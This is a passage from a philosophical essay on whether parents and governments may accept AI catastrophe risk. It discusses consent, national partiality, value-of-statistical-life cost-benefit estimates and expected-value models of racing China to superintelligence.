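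Another commenter pointed out that Bostrom's first model gives the same value to a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone and a launch that is certain to kill a randomly chosen 97% of people while giving the rest 1,400 years of life. Almost everybody would find the second launch monstrous. Bostrom answered that carrying out such a lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, and that its results would be much less equal. Both replies are reasonable, but they rely on considerations that life expectancy doesn't measure. If it matters who does the killing and how the losses are distributed, it may also matter who agreed to the risk.

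### Whether parents may accept the risk for a child

The surgery comparison is most convincing for a competent adult who chooses the operation himself, since he may accept the danger for reasons that nobody else shares. Parents deciding for a young child have less freedom, because doctors and courts generally expect the treatment to serve the child's own interests. That means comparing it with the alternatives, including waiting. If a ten-year-old will otherwise die within months, her parents may agree to an operation that kills one patient in three.

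They may not agree to a similar gamble for a healthy child. An operation that killed 15% of patients and gave the rest 20 extra years at the end of their lives would raise the life expectancy of the child in the example from 75 more years to about 81. The risk is well below the 21% that the formula allows her, but no responsible surgeon would perform the operation. The child loses little by waiting, the operation may become safer, and she can decide for herself as an adult. The thresholds in the table show when a gamble raises life expectancy, which isn't enough to show that a parent may take it for someone else.

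The standard is stricter still when the main benefit goes to a relative. Parents can sometimes allow a daughter to give bone marrow to her sick brother, because the danger to her is very small and she would suffer if he died. In the family example, launching now instead of in ten years adds five percentage points to the child's risk of death, mostly for the grandparent's sake. By comparison, an adult who donates a kidney has well under a one in a thousand chance of dying from the operation. If a girl had a one in twenty chance of dying from donating a kidney to her grandfather, her parents would have no right to consent.

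For the dying girl, by contrast, a risky launch is like last-resort surgery, and by the ordinary standard her parents could accept it on her behalf. But the same launch would put every other child at risk, including healthy children whose parents would refuse, and no parent has the authority to accept that risk for other people's children.

Häggström concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to consent to superintelligence would amount to banning it, but he thinks the consent of a solid majority of the world's population is a reasonable minimum. He is indignant that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. Bostrom replied to a similar complaint from Kulveit that a patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, but someone can still analyse the options to help him choose. That is a fair defence of the paper, but it doesn't settle who should decide about AI.

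A majority vote would be far better than a decision by a few companies, but it wouldn't be consent in the medical sense. A hospital can't operate on a child just because most of the other patients' parents are in favour. Governments do expose children to some risks by majority decision, such as those from roads and power stations, but they are expected to keep those risks small, and children can vote to change the rules when they grow up, which a child killed in an AI catastrophe could not do. The adults who voted would also include many old and ill people with a strong personal interest in hurrying, while the children, who have the most to lose, would have no vote.

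Supporters of faster AI can answer that the dying never consented to a delay. Barnett compares a government that blocks AI progress to someone who stops a surgeon at gunpoint from saving a patient. He argues that this harms the patient, and that calling the harm a "foregone benefit" doesn't change that. He is right that a delay can lead to deaths, and a government that imposed one for trivial reasons would wrong the people who died waiting. But the surgeon in his example endangers nobody except the patient. If the operation also had a 15% chance of killing everyone else in the hospital, including the children, it would be right to stop him and let the patient die, though it would be cruel to do so if that chance were one in a billion.

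## What a government owes its own citizens

Unlike most parents, governments can act on a large enough scale to substantially reduce the risk from AI. The same $4,600 that would buy five cents' worth of safety for one mother's family would buy $3.4 million worth for 340 million Americans, valued in the same way. A government that cared only about its own people would therefore have a much better reason than she has to spend money on AI safety. But governments also have duties to foreigners, and philosophers disagree about why governments may put their own people first.

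### Grounds for putting compatriots first

The political theorist David Miller bases the duty on national ties. In his view, a valuable relationship that is not inherently unjust can create special duties only if people could not have that relationship without recognizing those duties to each other. Miller argues that national ties can meet this condition. He adds that a nation must balance concern for its own members against duties of global justice, such as respect for foreigners' human rights.

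The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Patriotism* (2009) describes a similar argument by Andrew Mason, who bases the duty on citizenship. Citizens have equal standing in a body that controls much of their lives, and Mason thinks this relationship is valuable enough to require them to put each other's needs first. Igor Primoratz objects that if a woman comes across two strangers in mortal danger and can save only one, it is hard to believe that she must choose the one who is her fellow citizen.

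Primoratz's case is convincing about private citizens but not about governments. A consul organizing an evacuation from a war zone should give the first seats to citizens of the country that employs her, though a tourist with a spare seat in his car has no duty to favor his compatriots. The consul's duty comes from her job. Protection is the most basic task of a state, and its citizens pay for it through taxes and have to obey the state's laws, so they have a claim to protection that foreigners lack.

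Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, explains why it makes sense to give each state the job of protecting its own citizens. Everyone has a duty to help a drowning swimmer, but if hundreds of people rushed into the water they would get in each other's way, so the beach appoints a lifeguard. Hospital patients likewise do better with one doctor each than with a small fraction of every doctor's time. Goodin thinks national borders work the same way, by assigning each state the people it must protect. He compares refugees whose own state has failed them to a patient left without a doctor by a clerical error, and holds all states jointly responsible for them.

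On Goodin's account, a state's duty to its citizens is only an efficient way of carrying out the natural duties that everyone has to everyone. It has no moral weight of its own, unlike, perhaps, a mother's duty to her daughter, so other natural duties can sometimes override it.

Goodin also points out that states must treat foreigners better than citizens in some respects. Under international law, a government may let a factory emit fumes that harm its own people, but not if the fumes drift across the border. American law capped a nuclear operator's liability for an accident at $560 million, but that limit would not have bound Canadians harmed by an accident in Detroit. An AI catastrophe would cross every border, so if the same principle applies, a country with leading AI companies has a duty to foreigners to control those companies, even if its own citizens are happy to take the risk.

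### The comparison with racism

Gomberg (1990), in *Patriotism is like racism*, challenges the idea of favouring compatriots. Most people acquire both their race and their nationality at birth, and share them with millions of strangers. If it is wrong for a white employer to favour white applicants as "his own", it is not obvious why an American may favour Americans.

Caring more about compatriots does not by itself justify favoring them. McMahan points out in *The Limits of National Partiality* that racists could defend themselves in the same way. A mother may put her son first because she is his mother, and she would still owe him care if she felt nothing for him. McMahan places national partiality between partiality to family, which nearly everyone accepts, and partiality to one's race, which nearly everyone condemns, but he thinks it closely resembles neither.

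A better reply is that citizens live under the same laws, pay for the same defence and depend on the same officials, whereas people of the same race need not. But these shared institutions justify favouring citizens only in matters that the institutions deal with. *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* argues that partiality towards fellow nationals holds only in certain contexts or for certain goods. If so, a defence minister may have a reason to put citizens first that a landlord choosing tenants lacks.

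Bascara concedes more to the critics, and would allow special concern for a nation's economic well-being only if that nation is an oppressed developing country in an unjust global order. That would exclude the United States and Britain. But Bascara is discussing economic advantage, which one country can often gain at another's expense. A government that prevents human extinction for its citizens' sake also protects foreigners, who benefit without paying for it. Gomberg's objection is therefore weak against spending on AI safety, although foreigners could still complain that the money would have done them more good as aid. The objection would be much stronger against a government that made its own people safer by putting foreigners in greater danger.

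### What a small cut in risk is worth

When American officials decide whether a crash barrier or a limit on air pollution is worth its cost, they use the value of a statistical life. This value is based on what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death, and is not the price of any particular person's life. Economists ask people in surveys, or observe what they spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets and how much extra pay they require for dangerous work. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,410 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $14.1 million to prevent one death on average. The value of a statistical life is then $14.1 million.

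The US Department of Health and Human Services uses this figure for 2026, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million (Kearsley 2026, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*). The Department of Transportation's figure for 2024 is $13.7 million (DOT 2021, *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*). Both may be too high. In *Best Estimate Selection Bias in the Value of a Statistical Life*, Viscusi found that selective reporting distorts the published estimates and calculated a corrected average of $8.1 million.

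If the American government lowered the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it would save an expected 340,000 of the country's 340 million people. At $14.1 million per life, that is worth about $4.8 trillion, with an official range of $2.2 trillion to $7.3 trillion. These figures leave out foreigners and everyone not yet born.

The same reduction is worth far less to a small country. The table uses the American value of a statistical life throughout, although poorer countries would use a lower one.

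| Population | Expected lives saved by a cut of 0.1 points | What the cut is worth | Smallest cut that would justify spending $10 billion alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million | 340,000 | $4.8 trillion | 1 in 480,000 |
| 70 million | 70,000 | $990 billion | 1 in 99,000 |
| 10 million | 10,000 | $141 billion | 1 in 14,000 |
| 1 million | 1,000 | $14 billion | 1 in 1,400 |

If a programme to achieve this reduction cost $100 billion, the largest country in the table should pay for it even if nobody else helped, while the smallest should not. The smallest country would also be just as safe if it let the largest one pay, so it is tempted to free-ride, as one parent among millions is. The United States is tempted too, since it has only about 4% of the world's people and would receive a similarly small share of the benefit. A government can stop its citizens from free-riding by taxing them, but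 nobody can tax governments, so they would need a treaty.

### Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package

The most detailed calculation of this kind is in Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, without appealing to longtermism, justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do. They think longtermism would require more sacrifice than voters would accept. A government that gave overwhelming importance to future generations might cut pensions and medical care to build self-sufficient underground colonies, and its citizens would soon vote it out.

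Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next century: 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17% over the century, or 1.85% over a decade. On these estimates, an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

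Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year package of vaccines, systems for detecting new diseases, arms control, AI safety research and other measures. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They then calculate the benefit to Americans on cautious assumptions:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 points.
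2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 expected lives.
3. At $7 million each, the bottom of the transport department's range in 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. The benefit may not arrive for ten years. Discounting it at 7% a year, the highest rate that officials use, leaves $646 billion.

About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive in 2025. Their share is worth $517 billion, so the package passes the test even if future generations count for nothing. Shulman and Thornley think it would really lower the risk by about 0.5 percentage points. If it does, and a life is valued at $11.8 million with a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

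The calculation adds up the benefits to many people, but it doesn't depend on impartial aggregation. If Americans shared the cost equally, each would pay about $1,200, and a typical person alive today would get nearly $1,600 worth of safety in return. A mother would pay one share, and her daughter would get the protection funded by all 330 million shares. Some people, such as the very old, would gain less than they paid, but most would not have to sacrifice anything for strangers.

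Shulman and Thornley defend a package whose listed costs come to about $320 billion, of which at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. Most of the rest would go to preventing pandemics, so their result is mainly an argument for biosecurity. But on their cautious assumptions, and counting only Americans alive today, spending $10 billion on AI would be worthwhile on its own if it lowered the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 52,000.

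### Jones on how much to spend

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) asks how much a country should spend on AI risk in total, whereas Shulman and Thornley test a particular package. Jones starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger is spread over 20 years, spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified, provided the spending averts the danger.

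To allow for the possibility that it doesn't, Jones builds a model in which the risk falls as people spend more:

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ<sub>0</sub> + φδ<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−α*Nx*</sup>

Here δ<sub>0</sub> is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money can remove, *N* is the number of people, *x* is what each spends and α measures how well the money works. Each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. In the central case, the risk is 1%, money can remove half of it, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Jones gives future generations no value and finds that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. Giving weight to one future population as large as today's raises this to 29.5%.

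Jones also ran the model ten million times with different assumptions. The best amount to spend on reducing AI risk averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. In a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending reduced it too little.

These percentages look too high, even on Jones's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person. It would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth only $33,000 to each person at $10 million a life. The March 2025 version of the model seems to count the safety gained from ten years of spending but only one year of the cost. With all ten years of cost included, the first dollar in the central case buys about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the country should spend nothing. Spending 15.8% is then correct only if the initial risk is 10%.

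Several AI researchers, including Neel Nanda, put the risk that high. Under the corrected model, a government that believes them should spend a great deal, while one that puts the risk at 1% should spend nothing unless it can find measures that work better than Jones assumes.

### From "worth paying" to "owed"

A government that fails to build a worthwhile bridge is foolish, but it doesn't usually wrong anyone. Likewise, showing that protection from AI is worth its cost isn't enough to show that citizens have a right to it.

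Goodin's lifeguard example helps supply the missing step. Other swimmers stay out of her way because rescue is her job, so she can't treat it as optional. Similarly, private citizens may not inspect an AI company's laboratory or switch off its computers, even if they are frightened. The state keeps those powers for itself, and it taxes people partly to pay for their safety. If it does nothing about a serious danger, it leaves them worse off than if nobody had claimed the job of protecting them.

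How much a government owes its citizens depends on how likely the danger is, whether its measures would work and what else it could do with the money. A lifeguard's duty is limited in a similar way. She has to watch the water and go in when she has a reasonable chance of helping, but she doesn't owe every swimmer a successful rescue.

The probability is very uncertain. Shulman and Thornley call their estimates for AI the most speculative of the three, and mention that researchers in an earlier survey gave implausibly different answers when the questions changed slightly. But a government still has to investigate a possible threat to its citizens, just as a lifeguard has to take a closer look at something that may be a swimmer or a buoy. Governments can test new systems and make companies report dangerous incidents for a tiny fraction of the sums Jones discusses, and what they learn will help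 them decide whether to do more.

It is just as uncertain how much public spending would reduce the risk. In Jones's central case, spending $400 billion on AI risk would lower it by about 0.005 percentage points, and at that rate the spending would fail a cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley expect twenty times that reduction from their package, but it also covers pandemics and nuclear war, where officials have a better idea of what to buy. Neither figure comes from measurement. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit the available evidence, and find it plausible that their package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. That may well be right, but a finance minister would want more evidence before spending hundreds of billions. It would be sensible to start with a few billion and expand whatever works. Laws that slow or restrict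 dangerous projects need less public money, though companies and patients waiting for new treatments would bear much of the burden.

Even spending that works may not be the best use of the money. On the cautious assumptions, the $400 billion package costs about $2.2 million for each American life it saves. Shulman and Thornley point out that this is cheaper than many safety regulations, but a government that could save its citizens' lives for $1 million each by improving roads or clinics should do that first. Citizens also have claims to schooling and to care in old age, which a count of lives leaves out. In its guidance on the value of a statistical life, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS 2024) mentions equity, human dignity and fairness as values that analysts may need to consider even though they can't quantify them. Fairness can also be a reason to act on AI, since a few companies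 are imposing the danger on people who never agreed to it.

### The right to life

Some lawyers think states already have a legal duty to act on AI risk. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, base this duty on the right to life in international human rights law, which requires states to protect people from threats to their lives as well as not to kill them. They combine it with the precautionary principle from environmental law, which says that states should not postpone preventive measures for lack of scientific certainty when delay could lead to irreversible harm. Extinction would be irreversible, and although experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause it, Druzin and colleagues argue that the chance is not zero and conclude that states must regulate AI to reduce it.

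Courts have sometimes enforced a duty of this kind. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life after methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people who lived nearby. Experts had warned the authorities of the danger two years before the explosion. That was a known hazard at a particular place, and a court would find it harder to decide what a government should have done about a disputed danger from systems that nobody has built yet.

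The argument therefore depends heavily on the precautionary principle, and Druzin and colleagues accept that lawyers still debate exactly what the principle requires. The principle could also support the other side, because a long delay to medical AI would cause irreversible deaths too. Still, basing the duty on the right to life rather than on national ties avoids Gomberg's objection, because that right protects everyone under a state's authority, including foreign residents.

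### Whether citizens want safety or speed

Cost-benefit analysts infer what people want from what they pay for helmets and smoke alarms, but pollsters have asked people about AI directly. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. Only 9% wanted it to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. The Pew Research Center reported the same year that 58% worried more that the government would regulate AI too little, while 21% worried more that it would regulate AI too much.

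These answers don't show that Americans would pay $1,200 each to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Gallup asked about safety and data security together, so people who fear identity theft gave the same answer as people who fear extinction. Gallup also didn't mention how slower development might harm a relative with cancer. But these polls would give a government little support for claiming that its citizens had asked it to drop its safety rules to speed up AI.

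## The argument that loyalty to one's country requires winning the AI race

Voters who want safety rules might change their minds if they thought the rules would let a hostile country build superintelligence first. Some officials and technologists therefore favour racing, which means speeding up AI development to stay ahead of a rival, at some cost in safety. They appeal to the same duty that supports caution, the duty of a government to protect its own citizens:

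1. The country that builds superintelligence first will be able to dominate the others.
2. Our rival would do our citizens grave and perhaps permanent harm if it dominated them.
3. A government must protect its own citizens before anyone else.
4. So our government must get there before the rival does.

Like the argument for reducing AI risk, this argument relies on an agent-relative reason and doesn't depend on claims about the far future or on adding up everyone's welfare. Anyone who thinks a state has special obligations to its citizens must take the argument seriously.

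### The case for an American victory

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, made the case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his book-length *Situational Awareness* (2024). He compares a lead in superintelligence to the technological lead that the American-led coalition had over Iraq in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks billions of automated scientists could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

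Aschenbrenner doesn't expect nuclear weapons to save the country that comes second. Better sensors might find its submarines, tiny drones might sabotage its missiles, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. The winner could then impose its will abroad and make its rule at home permanent. A dictator would no longer need soldiers and policemen, who can mutiny, because he could use robots programmed to obey only him. Aschenbrenner admits that he doesn't know what the Chinese Communist Party intends. But it has detained a million Uyghurs and crushed a free Hong Kong, and he concludes from this record that Americans shouldn't rely on its restraint.

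The Gulf War shows how much better weapons can matter, but the coalition had spent decades building them and Iraq had no nuclear bomb. A new superintelligence would at first have only designs for weapons, and would still need factories to build them. Aschenbrenner suggests that hacking and a limited number of drones might be enough to disarm a nuclear power. Nobody can test this, and a country that wrongly believed it might start a war in the hope of winning. Lawfare noted that Aschenbrenner was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on his forecasts. That gives him an interest in being believed, though he could still be right.

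In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Alexander Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska argue that Silicon Valley's engineers have a duty to help defend the country that made their success possible. They complain that talented people have spent their careers on shopping and photo-sharing apps while America's adversaries press ahead with military AI. This is a special obligation based on gratitude, and a plausible one, since public money paid for much of the early research on computing. But an engineer who is grateful to her country might either build weapons for it or refuse to build a system that she thinks could kill everybody in it, depending on what she thinks would help.

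Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a more cautious strategy in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He wanted a coalition of democracies to gain a clear lead in powerful AI, partly by keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would then offer to share the benefits with countries that stopped competing with it. This strategy is compatible with his later call for a slowdown if the lead is meant to give the coalition time to be careful.

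### What the two governments have said

American policy has prioritized winning the AI race since 2025. President Trump opened the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) by calling "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. Several senior officials wrote in the introduction that the country with the largest AI industry would set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits", according to The Hill. They compared the contest to the space race. The government's web page for the plan, *AI Action Plan*, promises a golden age "for the American people", so the intended beneficiaries are clearly compatriots.

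The officials' reasons for winning the race justify much less risk than Aschenbrenner's. A country that fails to set technical standards loses money and influence, but its citizens keep their lives and liberties. The Soviet Union lost the race to the moon without falling under American rule. Coming second in a race for these stakes would be bad for Americans, but not nearly as bad as permanent subjection to a foreign dictator.

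Trump repeated the argument in September 2026, when technology executives called for a slowdown. He told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to stay ahead "because whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, wanted some safety measures but said that losing America's edge would threaten national security. After a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, later that month, Trump said that the United States would not slow down. He also rejected working with China on AI, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026) reports that he likened fears of human extinction to hoaxes.

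Trump's government has still taken some steps towards safety. The United States and China agreed at the summit to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. A few days later, Trump announced a voluntary accord on AI risks signed by the leaders of six American technology companies, as The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported.

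Chinese officials mostly speak of cooperation. In July 2026 Xi announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Xiong (2026), in *Riding the wave of innovation*, an article for China's state news agency, calls it a "public good" for improving global governance of AI. At talks in Shenzhen in November, Xi asked for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi also called for the "broad application" of AI at the same gathering, in the words of Xinhua's *China is advocate, promoter, forerunner in Asia-Pacific economic cooperation* (2026).

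These statements are weak evidence about what China would do with superintelligence, because a country that is behind has its own reasons to favour rules that would restrain the leader. In 2017 the Chinese government also adopted a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Still, the statements count against the assumption that China would reject any restraint America proposed.

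### The order of loves

The best-known recent appeal to ranked loyalties came from the American vice-president, JD Vance, in a debate about migration. In January 2025 Vance told Fox News that Christians should love their family first, then their neighbours, their community and their fellow citizens, and only then turn to the rest of the world. He later referred critics to the *ordo amoris*, or order of loves, an idea that goes back to Augustine. Pope Francis answered in February in a letter to the American bishops about mass deportations. He denied that Christian love spreads outward gradually from a person's own interests, and said the true order of love is found in the parable of the Good Samaritan, who helps an injured stranger.

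Neither Vance nor Francis was discussing AI. The day after Francis's letter, Vance told a Paris summit that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future, but that was a separate argument about jobs and American leadership.

An order of loves gives only limited support for racing, even for someone who sides with Vance. It ranks whom to help when there isn't enough help for everyone, which doesn't imply that those at the top may endanger those at the bottom. Thomas Aquinas, who developed the idea in the thirteenth century, taught that people should generally do most for those closest to them, but should sometimes help a stranger in extreme need before a father whose need is less urgent. Nearly everyone on Earth would be in extreme need if AI threatened to kill them.

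### When racing is good for a country's own citizens

It makes sense to ask whether racing would be good for a country's own people before asking what its government may do to foreigners. Racing would make them more likely to win, but also more likely to die in a catastrophe.

Suppose victory is worth 1 to an average citizen, an AI catastrophe is worth 0, and losing the race is worth *b*, which lies somewhere in between. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe if the government holds back and *d* the risk that racing adds. Let *w* be the chance of winning if it holds back and *q* the chance that racing adds. If the government holds back, a citizen can expect

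(1 − *p*)[*w* + (1 − *w*)*b*].

If it races, the citizen can expect

(1 − *p* − *d*)[*w* + *q* + (1 − *w* − *q*)*b*].

Subtracting one from the other shows that racing is better for the citizen if

(1 − *p* − *d*)*q*(1 − *b*) > *d*[*w* + (1 − *w*)*b*].

The left side is the gain from racing, which is an extra chance of winning instead of losing in a world that survives. The right side is the expected loss, which is the added risk of catastrophe multiplied by the value of the future it would destroy.

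Suppose *p* and *d* are both 5%, the country has an even chance of winning if it holds back, and racing adds 20 percentage points to that chance. If losing is worth 0.6, the expected gain from racing is 0.072 and the expected loss is 0.040, so the government should race. If losing is worth 0.8, the gain falls to 0.036 and the loss rises to 0.045, so it should hold back. The gain equals the loss when losing is worth about 0.76.

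These values are easier to judge as gambles. If losing is worth 0.6, a citizen would accept up to a 40% chance that everyone dies for a 60% chance of victory, rather than lose for certain. If it is worth 0.76, she would accept up to a 24% chance. Few parents would take a one in four chance of their children's deaths to stop another country setting technical standards. Some might take it to avoid a permanent tyranny of the kind Aschenbrenner fears. Families in Eastern Europe lived for four decades under governments that Moscow controlled. Many hated it, but most would probably have refused a one in four chance of their children's deaths to end it. Their experience is an imperfect guide, because a dictatorship armed with superintelligence could be much harsher and might never end.

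The break-even value of losing depends heavily on the other numbers. Each row of this table uses a 5% risk if the government holds back.

| Situation | Risk that racing adds | Chance of winning without racing | Chance that racing adds | Racing pays if losing is worth less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 5 points | 50% | 20 points | 0.76 |
| Racing adds little danger | 1 point | 50% | 20 points | 0.95 |
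| Racing adds more danger | 10 points | 50% | 20 points | 0.55 |
| Country already far ahead | 5 points | 90% | 10 points | 0.47 |
| Racing barely improves the odds | 5 points | 50% | 5 points | 0.29 |

If America leads "by a lot", as Trump claims, the case for racing is weaker. A country with a 90% chance of winning can raise that chance by at most ten percentage points, and because it will probably win anyway, racing puts a more valuable future at risk. If losing is worth 60% as much as winning, such a country should hold back. The case is stronger for a country in a close contest, unless its rival speeds up in response and cancels the advantage.

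A high initial risk also counts against racing, because victory is worth less if everyone will probably die anyway. If the risk is already 50% and the other numbers in the example stay the same, the gain from racing halves to 0.036, which is less than the loss of 0.040. So people who think catastrophe is likely have less reason to race and more reason to want safety research.

Aschenbrenner would object to treating speed as a cause of danger. He thinks the most dangerous situation is a close race in which neither side dares to pause. A country with a two-year lead could stop for six months at a critical moment to check that its systems were under control, but a two-month lead would be too short for that. If building a lead lowers the risk of catastrophe overall, *d* is negative and racing is better for citizens at any value of *b* below 1.

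This is the best argument for racing, but it works only if the leader eventually uses its lead to work on safety. A government that always wants to stay as far ahead as possible will never find the right moment to stop. Trump has given keeping America's lead as his reason for refusing to slow down. Amodei's call for a slowdown is closer to what Aschenbrenner's reasoning requires of a country that is well ahead.

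Many measures that help a country win don't require racing. Aschenbrenner's most urgent proposal is to secure American laboratories, because he believes China could easily steal their methods and even their finished models. He also praises American limits on selling advanced chips to China. Better security could raise the chance of winning without speeding up AI development, so it adds little or no risk of catastrophe. It also reduces how much racing could add to the chance of winning. A loyal government should therefore secure its laboratories before it asks them to work faster.

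The formula assumes that victory would be good for ordinary citizens. Aschenbrenner warns that anyone will find it hard to resist using superintelligence to crush opposition, and this applies to American leaders and executives too. Suppose there were a one in four chance that victory would leave a small group in permanent control at home, and that this would be no better for an ordinary American than losing to China. If losing is worth 0.6, victory would be worth 0.9 on average. The gain from racing would then fall from 0.072 to 0.054 and the harm would be 0.0375, so racing would still be better than not racing, but by only half as much. Citizens who want their country to win therefore also need to make sure that a small group can't use the victory to take permanent control.

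### Counting the rival's people

The argument so far assumes that foreigners' interests count for nothing. The outsider weight is how much a foreigner's interest counts compared with an equal interest of a compatriot. It ranges from 0, where a government ignores foreigners, to 1, where it is impartial.

Suppose the rival has an equally large population whose stakes mirror ours, so its people get 1 if their side wins and *b* if ours does. Racing makes their side more likely to lose and exposes them to the same added risk of catastrophe. In the main example, with *b* at 0.6, each of our citizens gains 0.072 − 0.040 = 0.032, while each of theirs loses 0.072 + 0.040 = 0.112. Racing is justified overall only if the outsider weight is below 0.032/0.112, or about 0.29.

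| Value of losing (*b*) | Gain to each of our citizens | Loss to each of theirs | Racing is justified only if the outsider weight is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.114 | 0.174 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.073 | 0.143 | 0.51 |
| 0.6 | 0.032 | 0.112 | 0.29 |
| 0.7 | 0.012 | 0.097 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | None | 0.081 | Never justified |

An impartial judge would reject racing in every row, because our extra chance of winning equals the rival's extra chance of losing. The two cancel out, leaving only the added danger. Someone who favours racing in these conditions must therefore give compatriots more weight than foreigners. If people in the rival country have a weight of 0.29, a benefit to one American would justify taking an equal benefit from up to about three and a half of them.

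In reality, China has about four times as many people as the United States. With the same stakes, that lowers the limit for an American government from 0.29 to about 0.07 and raises it for a Chinese government. If only these two countries counted and *b* were 0.6, China's gain from racing would exceed America's loss even if everyone counted equally, because more people would be on the winning side. American supporters of racing would rightly say that a headcount can't decide who should win, but they would then need another reason why America should.

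Most people live in neither country. Suppose the other 6.5 billion don't mind who wins, and that a future without catastrophe is worth 0.8 to each of them. Then American racing reduces the expected value of each one's future by 0.04, with no benefit in return. Including them lowers the limit for an American government to about 0.026, so an American would have to count for as much as 38 foreigners. A father who spends money on his own child instead of on children in extreme poverty shows far more partiality than that. But he only declines to help those children, whereas a government that races puts foreigners in danger.

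### If one side's victory would be better for everyone

The calculation changes if the stakes are not mirrored. Suppose an American victory would be worth 1 to everyone, including people in China, because it would leave them free, while a Chinese victory would be worth only 0.6 to everyone. Then American racing benefits each foreigner as much as it benefits each American, so it passes the test in the main example whatever the outsider weight is.

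Aschenbrenner says he fears dictators with superintelligence because nobody knows what the right values are, and a free society can still discover its mistakes. This argument is attractive, but it has nothing to do with loyalty. If it is right, Swiss and Chinese citizens have the same reason as Americans to hope that America wins. A patriot who relies on it should also be willing to see his own country lose to a freer one.

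People easily convince themselves that their own victory would be good for the world. *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reports on American officials who cast the United States as a superhero and China as the villain. Chinese officials could tell a story in which China shares the technology and America hoards it. Each government's record on free speech and fair trials is better evidence than either story, and on that evidence most people who value political freedom would prefer an American victory. But an American victory would have to be much better than a Chinese one to justify a serious risk of extinction. If a Chinese victory would be worth 0.8 to everyone, racing at the risks in the example would leave everyone worse off, including Americans.

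The winner could also make losing less terrible. Aschenbrenner suggests that once America is sure to win, it should promise not to interfere in China's affairs and should share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. If the Chinese government believed that promise, it would expect losing to be less bad for its citizens and would have less reason to race. A credible Chinese promise would do the same for Americans. But a country with complete military superiority can break its promises, so both governments would need some way to hold the winner to them.

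### Whether outsiders can complain

Samuel Scheffler calls outsiders' complaint against special obligations the distributive objection. It concerns the people left without the benefits of a duty, whereas the voluntarist objection concerns the burdens on the person who owes it. Suppose two neighbours become close friends and a third has no friends. The two enjoy their friendship and each also gains a stronger claim to the other's help, while the third gets neither. Citizens of rich countries are like the two friends, since they already have good schools and hospitals and also receive priority from the governments best able to help anyone.

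The usual answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws from the philosopher W. D. Ross, is that we can owe insiders more without owing outsiders any less. The friends still owe their neighbour everything they owed him before they became friends. In return for their advantages, each also has to help the other when the time comes. On this view, it doesn't matter that some people receive more, as long as everyone receives what they are owed.

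This answer does not justify racing, though it is a good defence of a government that spends its taxpayers' money on their safety. The race does not remove the claim of people in Kenya that nobody expose them to a serious risk of death without good reason. An American government that raised their risk by five percentage points to help Americans would give them less than it owed them. They would also bear part of the burden of protecting Americans, whereas the answer relied on insiders paying for each other's benefits.

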